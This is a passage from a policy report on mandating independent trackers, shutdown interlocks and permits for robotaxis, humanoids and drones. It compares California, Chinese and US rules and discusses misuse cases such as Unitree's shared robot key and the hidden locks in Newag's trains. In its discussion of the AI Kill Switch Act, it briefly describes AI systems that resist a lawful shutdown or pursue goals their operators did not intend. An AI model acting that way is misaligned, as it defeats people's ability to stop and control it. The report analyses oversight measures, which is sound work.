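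The share also depends on the area chosen. If all 2,000 robotaxis work in a central district with 40,000 registered vehicles, they make up 5% of vehicles there. In a country with 30 million vehicles, they make up less than 0.01%. Very small areas give misleading results, since one driverless tractor in a village with 20 tractors is 5%. A sensible area would be the territory of one emergency dispatch centre, because its crews have to deal with the blocked roads.

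San Francisco's power cut shows that even a small share of vehicles can cause trouble. Waymo had 829 cars operating in the affected area, equal to about 0.2% of the 400,000 to 500,000 vehicles registered in the city, though their share of moving traffic was probably several times higher. A duty that began at 5% of registrations would not have applied until the city had more than 20 times as many of these cars.

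### Reasons to wait

Some dangers depend on how many units are in use. One household's solar panels can't upset a national grid, but SMARD, a German electricity data service, explains that small installations feeding in power regardless of demand become a bigger problem for stability as they multiply. *Minimum demand and emergency backstop* (2024), by Australia's grid operator AEMO, gives a similar reason for wanting a remote off switch for rooftop panels, which at times now supply more than half the grid's power. A hundred stalled robotaxis can likewise close a ring road, whereas one is only a nuisance.

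Waiting also lets regulators learn what goes wrong. *The social control of technology* (Collingridge, 1980) describes a "dilemma of control" in which nobody can predict a technology's social effects early on, but by the time they are apparent, the technology is often too entrenched to control easily. This gives regulators reason to distrust early rules and also to worry about late ones.

Early rules can also commit everyone to technology that becomes obsolete. In many European cars, the eCall system contacts the emergency services after a serious crash over 2G or 3G phone networks, which operators are now closing. The European Commission's *EU study informs of eCall service gaps as 2G/3G networks shut down* (2026) reports that 64 million vehicles could lose the service and that replacement equipment for existing cars is unlikely before 2030. A tracker that depended on the same networks would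 also stop working when they closed.

Small makers would pay the most per machine. If certifying a tracker design costs €500,000, that comes to €5,000 per robot for a company that sells 100 and €10 for one that sells 50,000. A regulator could reduce that cost by certifying a standard tracker that any maker may buy, although each maker would still have to fit it and test the interlock.

### Reasons to start with the first machine

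A single machine can be dangerous however few others there are, as the Goodwood drone was. California barred Waymo from freeways in November 2026 without waiting for robotaxis to reach a particular share of deployment (Sinkewicz, 2026, *Waymo issues double safety recall days after California bans robotaxis from freeways*). The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* reports that the state acted because three cars had driven into closed construction zones and a fourth had tried to get past a police car that was holding back traffic. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane problem.

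Those four cars were fewer than one in 1,000 of the fleet of 4,488 (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). But because the cars share their software, four incidents can reveal a fault in all of them.

Adding equipment later is slow and expensive, as Germany found with its solar panels. Many older systems would switch off together if the grid's frequency rose to 50.2 hertz. This was harmless when there were few of them, but as their number grew, it could have cut a large amount of power at once. FNN's *Study on the 50.2Hz problem* (2011) put the cost of retrofitting them at €65 million to €175 million, with some costs still unknown. The government ordered the work in 2012, exempting systems of 10 kilowatts or less. According to pv magazine's *Germany retrofits 200000 PV installations to meet 50 Hz requirement* (2014), some 90,000 medium-sized systems were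 due for an upgrade by May, but coordinating owners, installers, manufacturers and network operators caused delays.

A class may also pass the threshold before anyone has counted it. The EU already uses a kind of share threshold in its Digital Services Act, which places extra duties on online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users, about 10% of the EU's population. Companies publish their own counts every six months, and the Commission must adjust the threshold if the population changes by 5% or more, as the European Commission's report *on the application of Article 33 of Regulation (EU) 2022/2065* (2025) explains.

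ChatGPT's search function went through the threshold between two counts:

| Six months ending | Monthly EU users of ChatGPT search |
|---|---|
| September 2024 | 11.2 million |
| March 2025 | 41.3 million |
| September 2025 | 120.4 million |
| September 2026 | 185.6 million |

The first two figures come from Search Engine Land, the third from Euronews (2025) and the last from OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)*. The European Commission designated ChatGPT on 31 August 2026, more than ten months after OpenAI had published a number far above the threshold. ChatGPT has until January 2027 to comply, according to the Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*, so it will have grown to about four times the threshold before the extra duties apply.

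These figures cover only search. Search users are only part of ChatGPT's user base, as Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) point out in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*. A robot law would face a similar question about how to count cars that drive themselves only on motorways.

The Commission can act faster. It designated the online shop Shein two months after the company reported 108 million users, and its 2025 review concluded that the threshold works well. But the number Shein reported was already more than twice the threshold.

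Even a count of one company's cars can be uncertain. The Machine Record notes that one report on Waymo's November recalls put the number of vehicles at 3,871, which is 617 fewer than Rivers reported. The lower number may come from an earlier recall in June, when ABC13 Houston's *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis due to software glitch* (2026) put the total at almost 4,000.

### What a two-year delay costs

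Suppose the class of 1,000,000 machines reaches 5%, the government starts writing the rule, and it takes effect two years later. If the number of autonomous machines grows by 50% a year, by then there are

50,000 × 1.5² = 112,500

autonomous machines, none of which has a tracker. From that day every new machine has one. After three more years there are 112,500 × 1.5³, or about 380,000, and without retrofits or retirements the original 112,500 still make up 30% of them.

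The growth rate affects the result in two ways:

| Yearly growth | Machines without trackers when the rule starts | Their share of the autonomous fleet three years later |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 84,500 | 46% |
| 50% | 112,500 | 30% |
| 70% | 144,500 | 20% |

Faster growth leaves more machines without trackers, but new machines with trackers outnumber them sooner. Waymo's fleet grew from almost 4,000 in June to 4,488 in November, an annual rate of a little over 30%, though five months of growth at one company is weak evidence for a whole class of machines.

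In the 50% case, the untracked share can't fall below 11% through growth alone, because the class contains only 1,000,000 machines. Retirement helps more. If owners scrap 15% of the old machines each year and the total still grows at the same rate, the untracked share after three years is 18% instead of 30%. Retirement is likely to be faster for robotaxis, which wear out quickly, than for tractors, which can easily work for 20 years.

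A government could start work earlier, so that the rule is in force when the share reaches 5%. If the share grows by 50% a year and the rule takes two years, work would have to start at 5% / 1.5² = 2.2%, or about 22,000 machines. Even then, 50,000 machines would lack trackers on the day the rule took effect. Two years is also optimistic, given that the aircraft tracking rule took almost 11.

South Australia has had this problem with solar panels. Since 28 September 2020, new systems there have had to accept remote disconnection, but existing ones are exempt until the owner replaces certain parts. The Government of South Australia acknowledged that the vast majority of its rooftop solar, more than 1,300 megawatts in total, could not be controlled. When the authorities first had to cut solar output, in March 2021, the new remote method accounted for only about 10 of the 67 megawatts cut, according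 to pv magazine's *South Australian rooftop solar switched off in search for stability* (2021). The network company cut most of the rest by adjusting the voltage at substations to trip household systems. Regulators have no similar workaround for a robot without a tracker.

### Other triggers

Lawmakers could avoid calculating a share by using something easier to measure:

| Trigger | Example | What it could miss |
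|---|---|---|
| Weight | Most EU drones over 250 grams | Many light machines blocking the same street |
| Fleet size | Extra permits for large robotaxi fleets, as Koopman and Cummings propose | Many small operators |
| Revenue and training cost | $500 million and $100 million in a US bill on AI shutdown | A heavy robot from a small company |
| Conduct | California's freeway ban | A danger that hasn't yet appeared |

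For danger from a single machine, weight is the most practical trigger for the duty, because the maker knows it before the first sale. The rule also needs a speed threshold, since kinetic energy is ½mv². A 1 kg drone at 20 m/s carries 200 joules, while a 68 kg humanoid walking at 1.5 m/s carries 77. These figures don't include the energy of a fall, so the rule would have to cover height too.

The revenue and training-cost figures come from the *AI Kill Switch Act* (Lieu, 2026), a bill aimed at large AI systems. They would be a poor fit for robots, but a fleet-size rule could adapt two of the bill's provisions. The bill adds together the revenue of affiliated companies, so a firm can't avoid the duty by splitting in two, and it has officials update the definitions every year.

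### Install first, activate later

A two-step rule would require the tracker and interlock in every new machine from the first unit, but location reporting would start only when the class reaches the threshold. In the example, the 112,500 machines would then need a signed activation message instead of a workshop visit. Registering each tracker at the factory would also provide the count of autonomous machines. San Mateo County supervisor Ray Mueller wants humanoid permits partly to get such data, which he told KQED "is like gold to public agencies".

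Whether fitting trackers early saves money depends on how likely the class is to reach the threshold. If a tracker costs €100 to fit in the factory and €600 to retrofit, and retrofitting is needed only if the duty eventually applies, early fitting is cheaper on average when the chance of that is above one in six. The chance is probably higher than that for robotaxis and lower for a novelty robot that sells 200 units.

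Equipment that sits unused may fail when it is needed. SA Power Networks' *CER Compliance Strategy* (2024) reports a 49% gap in August 2021 between the solar systems that should have been online under the South Australian rule and those the company's partners could control. The causes it lists include faulty installation, bad internet connections and changed Wi-Fi passwords. New South Wales now requires an on-site communication test at installation, according to the NSW Government's *Preparing for the NSW Emergency Backstop Mechanism* (2026). This test would catch a faulty installation but not a later password change. A dormant tracker should therefore send a short status message, without its position, about once a week, and the interlock should require a working tracker from the start.

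The tracker's radio could also become obsolete before activation. Britain is taking a smaller risk of this kind with next-generation eCall. Most new cars are getting the equipment now, but the UK government's *Next Generation eCall in cars and light commercial vehicles* (2026) warns that it may not operate before 31 March 2027. A delay of a few months is safe enough, but a tracker that might not be activated for ten years needs a radio that an approved workshop can replace.

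Some researchers would reject any dormant period. *The Closing Window* (2026) recommends always-on location hardware for new AI chips, because a mechanism that someone can disable can't verify that a chip is where it should be. For robots, a reasonable compromise is to require working remote shutdown from the first unit of any machine heavy or fast enough to injure somebody, and to delay only continuous location reporting until the threshold. A stop command is useful even with one robot in the city, but a live map mainly becomes useful when there are enough robots to block roads.

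Critics of the two-step rule can reply that dormant trackers make tracking easy to expand. Once every machine has one, a government can widen the tracking by changing a number in a regulation, and nobody has to buy or install anything. The digital rights group EFF warns that "mission creep is very real", though it was writing about weapons on police robots. The solar schemes give mixed evidence. According to the Government of Western Australia's *Emergency Solar Management*, South Australia used its switch once in the first year, for about an hour, which fits the promise to use it only as a last resort. But coverage tends to grow, and a report quoted by Renew Economy called for extending Queensland's scheme to all rooftop systems.

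That extension kept the original purpose of protecting the grid. Location data has many more uses than a solar switch, so the objection is stronger for robots. Legislators could write the threshold and the permitted uses into the statute so that a minister couldn't change them alone, although a later parliament still could. The tracker also shouldn't store positions while dormant, because activating it would then reveal months of past journeys.

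## Which permits and laws could enforce it?

An operating permit can require a machine to have a tracker and an interlock that stops it from running without the tracker. Manufacturers then have to fit both devices if the law makes it an offence to run a machine without a permit. The regulator can also revoke the permit if a company breaks the conditions, which usually costs the company far more than a fine.

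In September 2025 Waymo was making more than a million passenger trips a month in California, according to the California Assembly Transportation Committee's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a briefing for state legislators. If the average fare was $20, losing half the fleet would have cost Waymo about $10 million a month in fares, the same as 20,000 fines of $500. In ABC7 San Francisco's *Driverless cars can now get citations; autonomous trucks get testing green light*, Philip Koopman says that a fine of several hundred dollars means little to a big company, and that what happens after the citation matters more.

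### From application to suspension

A company applying to run 1,000 delivery robots in a city would describe the robots, the streets they would use and the staff who would answer emergency calls. The regulator could let the company start with a few supervised robots and expand if they did well. California does this with driverless cars, which must complete 50,000 miles of testing with a safety driver before they can drive without one. Heavy lorries need 500,000 miles, and vehicles that stay below 25 mph need 10,000. The Assembly committee counts 36 companies with permits to test with a driver, but only three have ever received a permit for regular service without one.

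Inspectors can learn little about a tracker from test mileage. A robotaxi that covers 250 km a day reaches 50,000 miles in less than a year, while a computer failure that stops it from responding to commands might happen once in 1,000 machine-years, as in the earlier example. Inspectors would have to cause such failures themselves. They could crash the main computer, cut the main power and cover the antennas, then check that the machine reported the problem and came to a safe stop.

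The hardware test should also check for false alarms. In October 2021 a test car from the Chinese company Pony.AI hit a road divider and a street sign in California. Federal investigators found that its software had flagged a harmless rounding error as a mismatch in the car's location and shut down. The car crashed within 2.5 seconds. A tracker that compares positions could raise the same false alarm, so a mismatch should trigger a safe stop, not a sudden loss of control.

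The next step is registration, which links each robot's identification code to its tracker's public key, its owner, its operator and its software version. The tracker then reports positions automatically, but the company still has to report incidents, and the regulator learns only about those that fit its definition. California's new rules require a report when a driverless car stops in a traffic lane and somebody has to retrieve it or drive it away. The California Assembly Transportation Committee notes that the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) previously heard about such cases only from social media and the news. A tracker would have recorded all 1,593 of Waymo's long stops during San Francisco's power cut, whereas the new rules would cover only the 60 or so in which the car didn't drive on by itself.

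Inspectors don't have to check every machine. If 20 of a company's 1,000 robots have dummy trackers, a random check of 50 robots has about a 65% chance of finding at least one, and a check of 150 has a 96% chance. Most delivery robots return to a depot to charge, so inspectors could check 150 in an unannounced visit at night.

A regulator needs to be able to respond in proportion to a problem, but until 2026 the DMV could only suspend or revoke a permit. In August 2023, when cars from Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, were freezing at junctions and blocking emergency crews, the department instead agreed a voluntary 50% cut in the fleet with the company. On 2 October that year, a human driver knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise car, which stopped, then moved again and dragged the pedestrian 20 feet (6 metres). The DMV withdrew Cruise's driverless permits after claims that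 the company had paused its video of the crash before the dragging began. A sealed tracker's motion sensor would have recorded the second movement, regardless of how much of the video Cruise showed.

The department can now limit a company's fleet size, its hours or the roads it uses, or require a person on board. The company can ask for the restriction to end once it has data showing it has fixed the problem. The November 2026 freeway ban on Waymo is one such restriction.

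These orders still depend on the company to carry them out. With an interlock, a suspension could lock the robots once they had parked, so the company could not secretly keep some of them working.

### Who answers for the machine?

A robotaxi company that builds, owns and runs its cars is easy to hold responsible. Responsibility for a humanoid in a restaurant may be split between the maker that writes its software, the leasing company that owns it and the restaurant that decides when it works. If the robot spills hot soup on a customer, each can blame the others. Julie Lind of the San Mateo Labor Council told KQED that using humanoids in restaurants, factories and shops raises the question of who is accountable when something goes wrong.

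Each party's duties could match what it controls. The maker would be responsible for the design, including the interlock and any software updates. The owner would register the robot and maintain its tracker. The operator would hold the permit, respond to alarms and keep the robot inside its permitted area. If a restaurant ignored alarms, the regulator could then suspend its permit without affecting anyone else. The regulator could also withdraw its approval of a model with a defective interlock, which would stop every robot of that type.

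Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 divides responsibility in a similar way. Every vehicle authorised to drive itself must have an "authorised self-driving entity", typically its manufacturer or software developer, which is responsible for how it drives. If nobody on board can take over, a licensed operator must oversee the journey. A person who is there to take over is generally not liable for how the car drives itself. The government can suspend or withdraw the authorisation, and a company that withholds or falsifies safety information commits an offence. That offence would fit a case like Cruise's. The Act does not itself require an independent tracker or give the police a remote stop command.

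Permits work best for companies that apply for them, because an owner who never applies has no permit to lose. The law therefore also needs powers over the machine. Shops could refuse to sell a robot that isn't in the register, and customs officers could hold an imported one until a workshop had fitted and tested an approved tracker. On the street, an officer with a portable verifier would get no valid response from an unregistered robot and could impound it.

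Home-built machines are harder to control because nobody sells them as robots. A student can buy motors, a battery and a small computer separately. Banning home-built robots would be hard to enforce and would discourage people from learning to build them. A regulator could instead exempt light, slow machines and anything that stays on private land. The builder of a heavier machine could buy a certified tracker with matching motor electronics and take the finished machine for inspection. Britain already inspects home-built cars individually before they can go on the road. The exemption should cover only a few machines per builder, so that a company can't describe its whole fleet as home-made.

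### How much of the proposal do current measures cover?

The table compares existing rules with plans and bills that have no legal force yet.

| Measure | Identification | Real-time tracking | Remote shutdown | Independent hardware | Operating permit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's driverless-car rules | Yes | By the company | By the company | No | Yes |
| China's humanoid codes | Yes | No | No | No | No, but makers must register robots before sale |
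| China's planned humanoid ethics standard | Yes | None announced | None announced | None announced | No |
| San Mateo County's resolution | No | No | An emergency stop would be enough | No | Planned |
| AI Kill Switch Act (bill) | No | No | Of AI models | No | No |
| California's AI recommendations | No | No | Of AI models | No | No |
| Massachusetts robotics bill | No | No | No | No | No |

None of them requires a tracker or switch that the machine's main computer can't command, and neither does the American Remote ID rule for drones.

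### Driverless cars in California

California comes closest to the proposal. Since 2018 its rules have required a link that gives a remote operator each driverless car's location and status in real time. A 2024 law, AB 1777, also requires that the operator be able to immobilise the car. But the company that runs the cars controls both the tracking and the shutdown, and neither has to work if the car's own computer fails.

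The 2026 rules distinguish between two kinds of remote operator. A remote driver steers or brakes the car in real time. A remote assistant gives the car advice or a new goal, such as confirming that a dark traffic light is out of order, while the car drives itself. Both must be able to bring the car to a controlled stop and must follow instructions from emergency crews. They must also have held a driving licence for at least three years, with no points for negligent driving. Remote drivers of heavy lorries may drive for no more than 11 hours within a 14-hour shift, but the rules set no such limit for remote drivers of smaller vehicles.

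Fire and police officials can electronically order autonomous cars out of an area. The California DMV can restrict or suspend the permit of a company whose cars stay in or enter the closed area, so the order has some force even without an interlock. The order would have less force against a hijacked car, because the hijacker has no permit for the DMV to suspend.

The police have a weaker tool for traffic offences. An officer who sees a driverless car break a traffic rule can write a notice of noncompliance and leave it in the car with the registration papers. The company then has 72 hours to pass the notice to the DMV, or 24 hours if the officer has marked the driving as dangerous. The police don't have to send the DMV a copy, and the Assembly committee found no clear way for them to check that the DMV had received the notice. The rules set no penalty for the offence either. If officers could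 enter the car's identification code straight into the register, the company wouldn't have to report itself.

California's DMV probably couldn't add an independent tracker to its permit conditions on its own authority. According to its *Final Statement of Reasons*, commenters objected that the draft definition of an emergency geofencing message went beyond what AB 1777 allowed, and the department agreed and changed it. Requiring separate hardware in every car would be a much larger addition, so the legislature should put it in a statute.

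### China's codes and planned standards

China launched its identity codes for humanoids in May 2026. According to the state broadcaster CGTN, each code has 29 characters: two for the country, four for the company, six for the model and seventeen for the individual robot. Every humanoid sold or used in China must be registered, a rule CGTN summarises as "no code, no market access". Makers must recall robots with a common defect, and nobody may refurbish and resell a scrapped one.

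This is useful for controlling sales, but it isn't an operating permit. A permit sets conditions on how the owner uses the robot, and the authorities can withdraw it. CGTN and Zhou mention no power to stop a working robot by cancelling its code. Coverage is also incomplete. More than 100 companies had joined by June, in an industry with over 500 "key enterprises", though some of those may make parts rather than whole robots.

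Xie Shaofeng, who chairs the standards committee behind the system, justified collecting more than a code by telling Xinhua that without real-time, trustworthy data, it is hard to distinguish a user's mistake from a product defect after an accident. That argument supports a tamper-resistant recorder more than a tracker, because an investigator needs to know what the robot's motors and sensors were doing and can wait until the next day for the data.

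On 2 December 2026 the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) published plans for nine compulsory national standards for humanoid robots. MIIT's *关于公开征求《人形机器人 电气安全要求》等9项强制性国家标准制修订计划项目意见的公示* (2026) invited public comment from 3 to 9 December on whether to start work on these standards, so the plans don't yet bind any manufacturer.

The ethics standard would require a unique code that nobody can alter. Stan (2026) explains in *China wants humanoid robots to have a one-click off switch for emotions* that the code is meant to lead investigators to whoever is responsible for an ethical breach. The switch in the title turns off a robot's emotional mode, so that it stops acting like a companion. A person has to be there to use the switch, and the robot's motors keep running, so it is neither a remote shutdown nor an emergency stop.

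According to Stan, the other eight standards cover electrical safety, mechanical safety, chargers, electromagnetic compatibility, cryptography, sensitive personal data, data recording and management of the whole machine. Neither Stan nor Zhou mentions a duty to report location or accept a remote stop command. If China added one, the standard on whole-machine management would be an obvious place for it. The cryptography standard could help protect a tracker's signing key. The proposed privacy rules could conflict with tracking, since the ethics standard would also require informed consent for data collection and automatic protection in private settings.

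### San Mateo County and Massachusetts

On 11 August 2026 the supervisors of San Mateo County unanimously passed Ray Mueller's resolution on commercial humanoid robots. The resolution only requires county staff to draft an ordinance, and no company needs a permit until the supervisors pass that ordinance. ABC7 San Francisco's *San Mateo County one of 1st places in US to pass resolution* (2026) nevertheless lists permits and emergency kill switches among the resolution's "new requirements".

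Under Mueller's proposal, an applicant would have to show that its robots had emergency kill switches, met sanitation and disability-access standards, and had no active recalls or pattern of catastrophic failure. Cartwright reports that a trained person would also have to supervise each robot on site at all times. Because someone would always be nearby, a button on the robot's back would satisfy the kill-switch requirement. The supervision requirement would be stricter in practice. For example, Tau Robotics' cleaning robots in San Francisco have remote supervisors, so they would not qualify if the company offered the same service to businesses in San Mateo County.

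Press reports also mention "tracking". Mueller told ABC7 that the county could keep track of "bad companies" and job losses, and he told KQED that permits could show how quickly robots were spreading. The county would learn how many humanoids a hotel had, but not where in the building they were. Mueller said the measure wasn't meant to ban the technology or even put guardrails on it. Permit fees could also pay for equipment to fight battery fires, which is a more immediate use for a county with few humanoids.

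The county can ask whether a robot has been recalled, but it probably has no laboratory to test an interlock. It could instead accept only robots with a tracker certified by a state or national body, once such a tracker exists.

The Massachusetts robotics bill, H.5444, would regulate how people use robots. It would ban armed robots and make it illegal to use a robot to threaten, criminally harass or physically restrain somebody, with exemptions for the police. The state's House of Representatives passed it by 155 to 1 on 20 May 2026, according to Ron Mariano's *House Passes Judiciary, Public Health and Transportation Bills* (2026). The bill was in the Senate's Ways and Means Committee in June, according to *Massachusetts Advances Framework for Responsible Use of Robotics*, an analysis by the law firm Mintz. The formal session was due to end on 31 July, and there seems to be no report of a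 Senate vote.

The bill covers none of the proposal's five parts, but one of the bill's enforcement methods would be worth borrowing. As well as setting criminal penalties, it lets people harmed by a violation sue for damages or ask a court to stop the violation. If a tracking law did the same, a pedestrian injured by an unregistered robot could sue without waiting for a regulator to act. Lawsuits would help less if nobody could trace the robot to its owner.

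### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) on 23 July 2026. It had not become law by early December and will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the current term ends on 3 January 2027.

The bill would cover only companies that meet three conditions. The company must run an AI system that took more than $100 million worth of computing power to develop, or a product that contains one. It must offer that technology to others through a "programmatic interface, hosted service, or other similar mechanism". And it and its affiliates must have earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous year.

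Lieu's bill doesn't exclude robots. It defines an AI system to include hardware that uses AI to operate autonomously, and a humanoid robot controlled by a large model is a product that contains such a system. When he introduced the bill, Lieu spoke of AI that takes actions such as "controlling transportation systems" (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*, 2026).

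The other conditions would exclude most robot companies today. At $20 a trip, Waymo's million trips a month in California would bring in $240 million a year, less than half the revenue threshold, although Waymo also operates elsewhere and has grown since those figures. Lawyers could argue over whether a robotaxi passenger is using a "hosted service". A small firm that rents a large model to control its humanoids would not be covered because its revenue is too low, but the company that supplied the model could be.

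A covered company would need the technical ability to stop its model from running, cut off users, suspend particular accounts and shut the system down. These are all actions on software, and the bill doesn't require a drone to land or a humanoid to kneel when its model stops, or anyone to report where the machines are. In writing the detailed rules, the government would have to consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure and milder steps, such as slowing the model or moving the operations that depend on it to a backup. For robots that take instructions from a remote model, the backup is the most important of these.

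The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a shutdown after deciding that a "covered incident" had occurred. Covered incidents include unintended behaviour that kills at least ten people or causes $100 million of damage, interference with a lawful shutdown, and a loss of control in which the system pursues a goal its developer or operator didn't intend. A driverless car that hit one person because of a faulty sensor would not reach the casualty threshold. But if the car's model ignored an order to stop, the number of casualties wouldn't matter. The text requires an incident before a shutdown can be ordered, although Lieu's office describes the power as covering systems that "can cause catastrophic harm".

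Companies that broke the law could face penalties of up to $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for violating the emergency provisions. An appeal to the Secretary would not suspend the order. A company with $500 million in annual revenue earns about $1.4 million a day, so the maximum emergency penalty for each day of violation would equal about two weeks' revenue. For a company with $50 billion in annual revenue, the same penalty would be about 15% of a day's revenue, and the possibility of a court order might matter more.

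The company would have to confirm that it had carried out the order, and officials would verify this through an audit, telemetry or an inspection. A robot law could copy that verification by having inspectors visit a sample of the machines whose trackers had reported a stop.

### California's order on AI models

California has been considering similar powers at state level. On 18 September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom signed an executive order on AI safety. *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (Kuang, 2026) reports that it revived parts of a bill he had vetoed in 2024, including a kill switch. *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* (CBS News, 2026) explains that Newsom only asked experts to consider a switch, although some headlines suggested it was now compulsory.

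The resulting recommendations came out on 18 November. Under them, companies would develop verified procedures for shutting down their models, and the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). They also propose independent safety tests during training, development and deployment. Newsom leaves office in January 2027, so it will be up to his successor and the legislature to turn the recommendations into law.

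California's AI executive order concerned the most capable AI models. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts to deliver on his AI executive order* (2026) describes the idea under study as an emergency shutoff for "frontier models". If such a model controlled robots, a state order could cut off their instructions, but the state would still need a permit scheme to find or stop the robots.

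### Local, national and foreign authorities

The authority that sees the problems driverless cars cause often has no power over their permits. In January 2023, San Francisco's county transportation authority asked the state's Public Utilities Commission to refuse Waymo's request to offer commercial service throughout the city. It cited emergency calls about driverless cars that had blocked traffic, sometimes for hours. That August, the commission allowed Cruise to run a commercial service around the clock, and Cruise's cars caused a series of disruptions within days.

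If every city had full control, a delivery company that worked in 50 cities might need 50 kinds of tracker. It would be more practical for a national body to certify the hardware and for states or cities to decide how many machines could run, where and when. The same permit could give local emergency officials narrower powers, such as the power they already have in California to close an area to driverless cars.

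In the United States, the federal government sets safety standards for vehicle design, while states license vehicles and drivers. If a federal standard covers some aspect of a vehicle's performance, a state generally can't set a different one. No federal standard covers independent trackers for driverless cars, so California could probably require them first, but a later federal rule might replace California's.

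A second conflict arose in December 2025, when President Trump signed an executive order against state AI regulation. *Trump’s AI executive order advances corruption, not innovation* (2025), from the Governor of California, called the order a threat to preempt, or override, state laws. It followed failed attempts in Congress to pass a moratorium on such laws, according to KQED's *Trump’s AI Order Provokes Pushback from California Officials and Consumer Advocates*. An executive order can't repeal a state law, but the federal government can challenge the law in court. San Mateo's conditions on fire safety and sanitation look like ordinary local business rules. A requirement for how a robot's software must respond to a shutdown order would be easier to challenge as AI regulation. Mueller expects the state or federal government to regulate humanoids eventually.

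Borders make enforcement harder because the machine, its operator and its maker may be in three different countries. The DMV told the Assembly committee that it accepts foreign driving licences, so the person who can immobilise a car in San Francisco may be on another continent. California can't easily inspect a control room abroad or question its staff, but it can suspend the company's state permit. The permit could also require a legal representative in the state and a way to send stop commands without going through the foreign office. The AI Kill Switch Act would allow investigations abroad only where applicable law permits them, which would often mean asking the other government for help.

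China's code begins with a country identifier, and Yu Xiuming of the China Electronics Standardization Institute told CGTN that the system could provide a technical basis for international recognition. A shared code would let police in another country identify a robot they had found. They would still need access to the Chinese register to learn who was responsible for it, and the countries would have to agree on who could see which records.

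Many countries accept each other's approvals of car parts under United Nations vehicle regulations, so a headlamp approved in one doesn't need to be tested again in another. The United States isn't part of that system and lets makers certify their own cars, so a tracker approved in Germany would probably need separate American paperwork even if both countries wanted the same device.

Countries have to cooperate more closely on live reports than on headlamps. Otherwise the reports will go only to the machine's home country, as fishing boats' reports often do. If a driverless lorry crosses from Estonia into Latvia, the Latvian register needs the lorry's public key before it arrives, and the lorry's tracker has to accept signed orders from Latvia while it is there. Without these arrangements, the lorry would appear unregistered to the Latvian police, and only Estonian officials could stop it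 remotely.

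## Who could misuse the switch or the location data?

Criminals, manufacturers, foreign governments and the government that runs the scheme could all have reasons to misuse the switch or the location data. Anyone who obtains the signing key can stop machines as easily as the police can, because a tracker can check the signature on a stop order but not the motive behind it. The location reports show anyone who can read them where the machines go and whom they serve.

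### One key for a whole fleet

*Cybersecurity AI* (Mayoral-Vilches, Makris and Finisterre, September 2025) described a serious flaw in the G1, a humanoid robot from the Chinese company Unitree. A weakness in its wireless set-up let an attacker take full control. The secret key meant to prevent this was the same in every unit, so someone who extracted it once could use it on any other G1. The researchers also showed that a hijacked robot could help prepare attacks on other computer systems.

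Apart from these weaknesses, they considered the G1's security design the most mature they had seen in a commercial robot. *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* (2026), a survey of robot dogs, notes that the flaw's official vulnerability record covers two of Unitree's humanoids and two of its robot dogs. At least one other robot in the survey had no reported flaws, but no independent security audit of it had been published, so the lack of reports is weak evidence that it is secure.

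Giving each robot its own key makes it much slower to attack many robots. If a laboratory needs a month to extract one key, it could take over 10,000 robots that share a key in a month, but it would need more than 800 years if each robot had its own.

Each tracker signs its reports with its own key, but the regulator signs stop orders for every robot with a single private key. All trackers check those orders with the matching public key, which is harmless if it leaks. But a thief who stole the private key from the regulator, or a bribed employee, could send valid stop orders to the whole fleet without touching a robot.

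A compulsory switch would give attackers a new target in every machine, though Unitree's robots were open to attack without one. A stop channel can be much less dangerous than a channel for setting up or steering a robot, because it needs only a few commands. A thief with the stop key could kill people by trapping cars in a tunnel or bringing down drones, but couldn't steer a car into a crowd.

### The Polish trains that wouldn't start

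An independent Polish workshop, SPS, won a contract to service eleven Impuls trains for a regional railway, bidding about $750,000 less than Newag, the trains' manufacturer. BadCyber's *Dieselgate, but for trains* (2023) recounts how SPS followed a manual of some 20,000 pages and finished servicing the first train in spring 2022. The train's computer indicated that everything was ready, but the motors got no power. The same thing happened with the second train. The railway had to cut its timetable, and SPS faced penalties of over $1,000 a day.

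SPS hired members of Dragon Sector, a group of Polish hackers, who compared the computers of trains that ran with those of trains that didn't. They found code, not mentioned in the manual, that disabled a train once it had spent at least ten days at certain map coordinates. The coordinates were those of workshops that could service the trains, including several that didn't belong to Newag. Other code locked a train when someone replaced a particular part, or after the train had travelled a million kilometres.

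In November and December, one train reported a broken compressor, and therefore failed, from the 21st to the end of the month. Dragon Sector examined 29 trains in all and found undocumented functions in 24.

Newag denies installing the locks. In its chronology, Newag (2025) refuses responsibility for faults that it blames on unauthorised interference by hackers, whom it accuses of endangering passengers. It has also sued SPS and the researchers for copyright infringement, demanding almost six million złotys (about €1.4 million). But Woźniak points out in *Newag admits* that Newag itself states in its suit that the researchers installed no modified software. They had changed stored settings, which was enough to free most of the locked trains. The admission makes it hard to blame the researchers for the locks, though it doesn't establish who wrote the code.

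Woźniak reports that Poland's computer emergency team found the researchers' conclusions trustworthy. According to the Central Anti-Corruption Bureau's *Inspection of the contract for the supply of electric multiple units*, officers have been examining a contract for 17 Newag trains since March 2024. Rollingstock World's *Litigation over IT scandal involving Newag trains begins* reports that the antitrust authority and prosecutors are also looking into the affair, and that SPS was preparing a counterclaim. There seems to be no published judgment on who was responsible.

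The code, whoever wrote it, combined satellite positioning with a hidden lock, and for months the railway couldn't tell a lock from a breakdown. A robot maker could use the same combination to punish owners who choose a cheaper repairer and pass it off as a safety feature.

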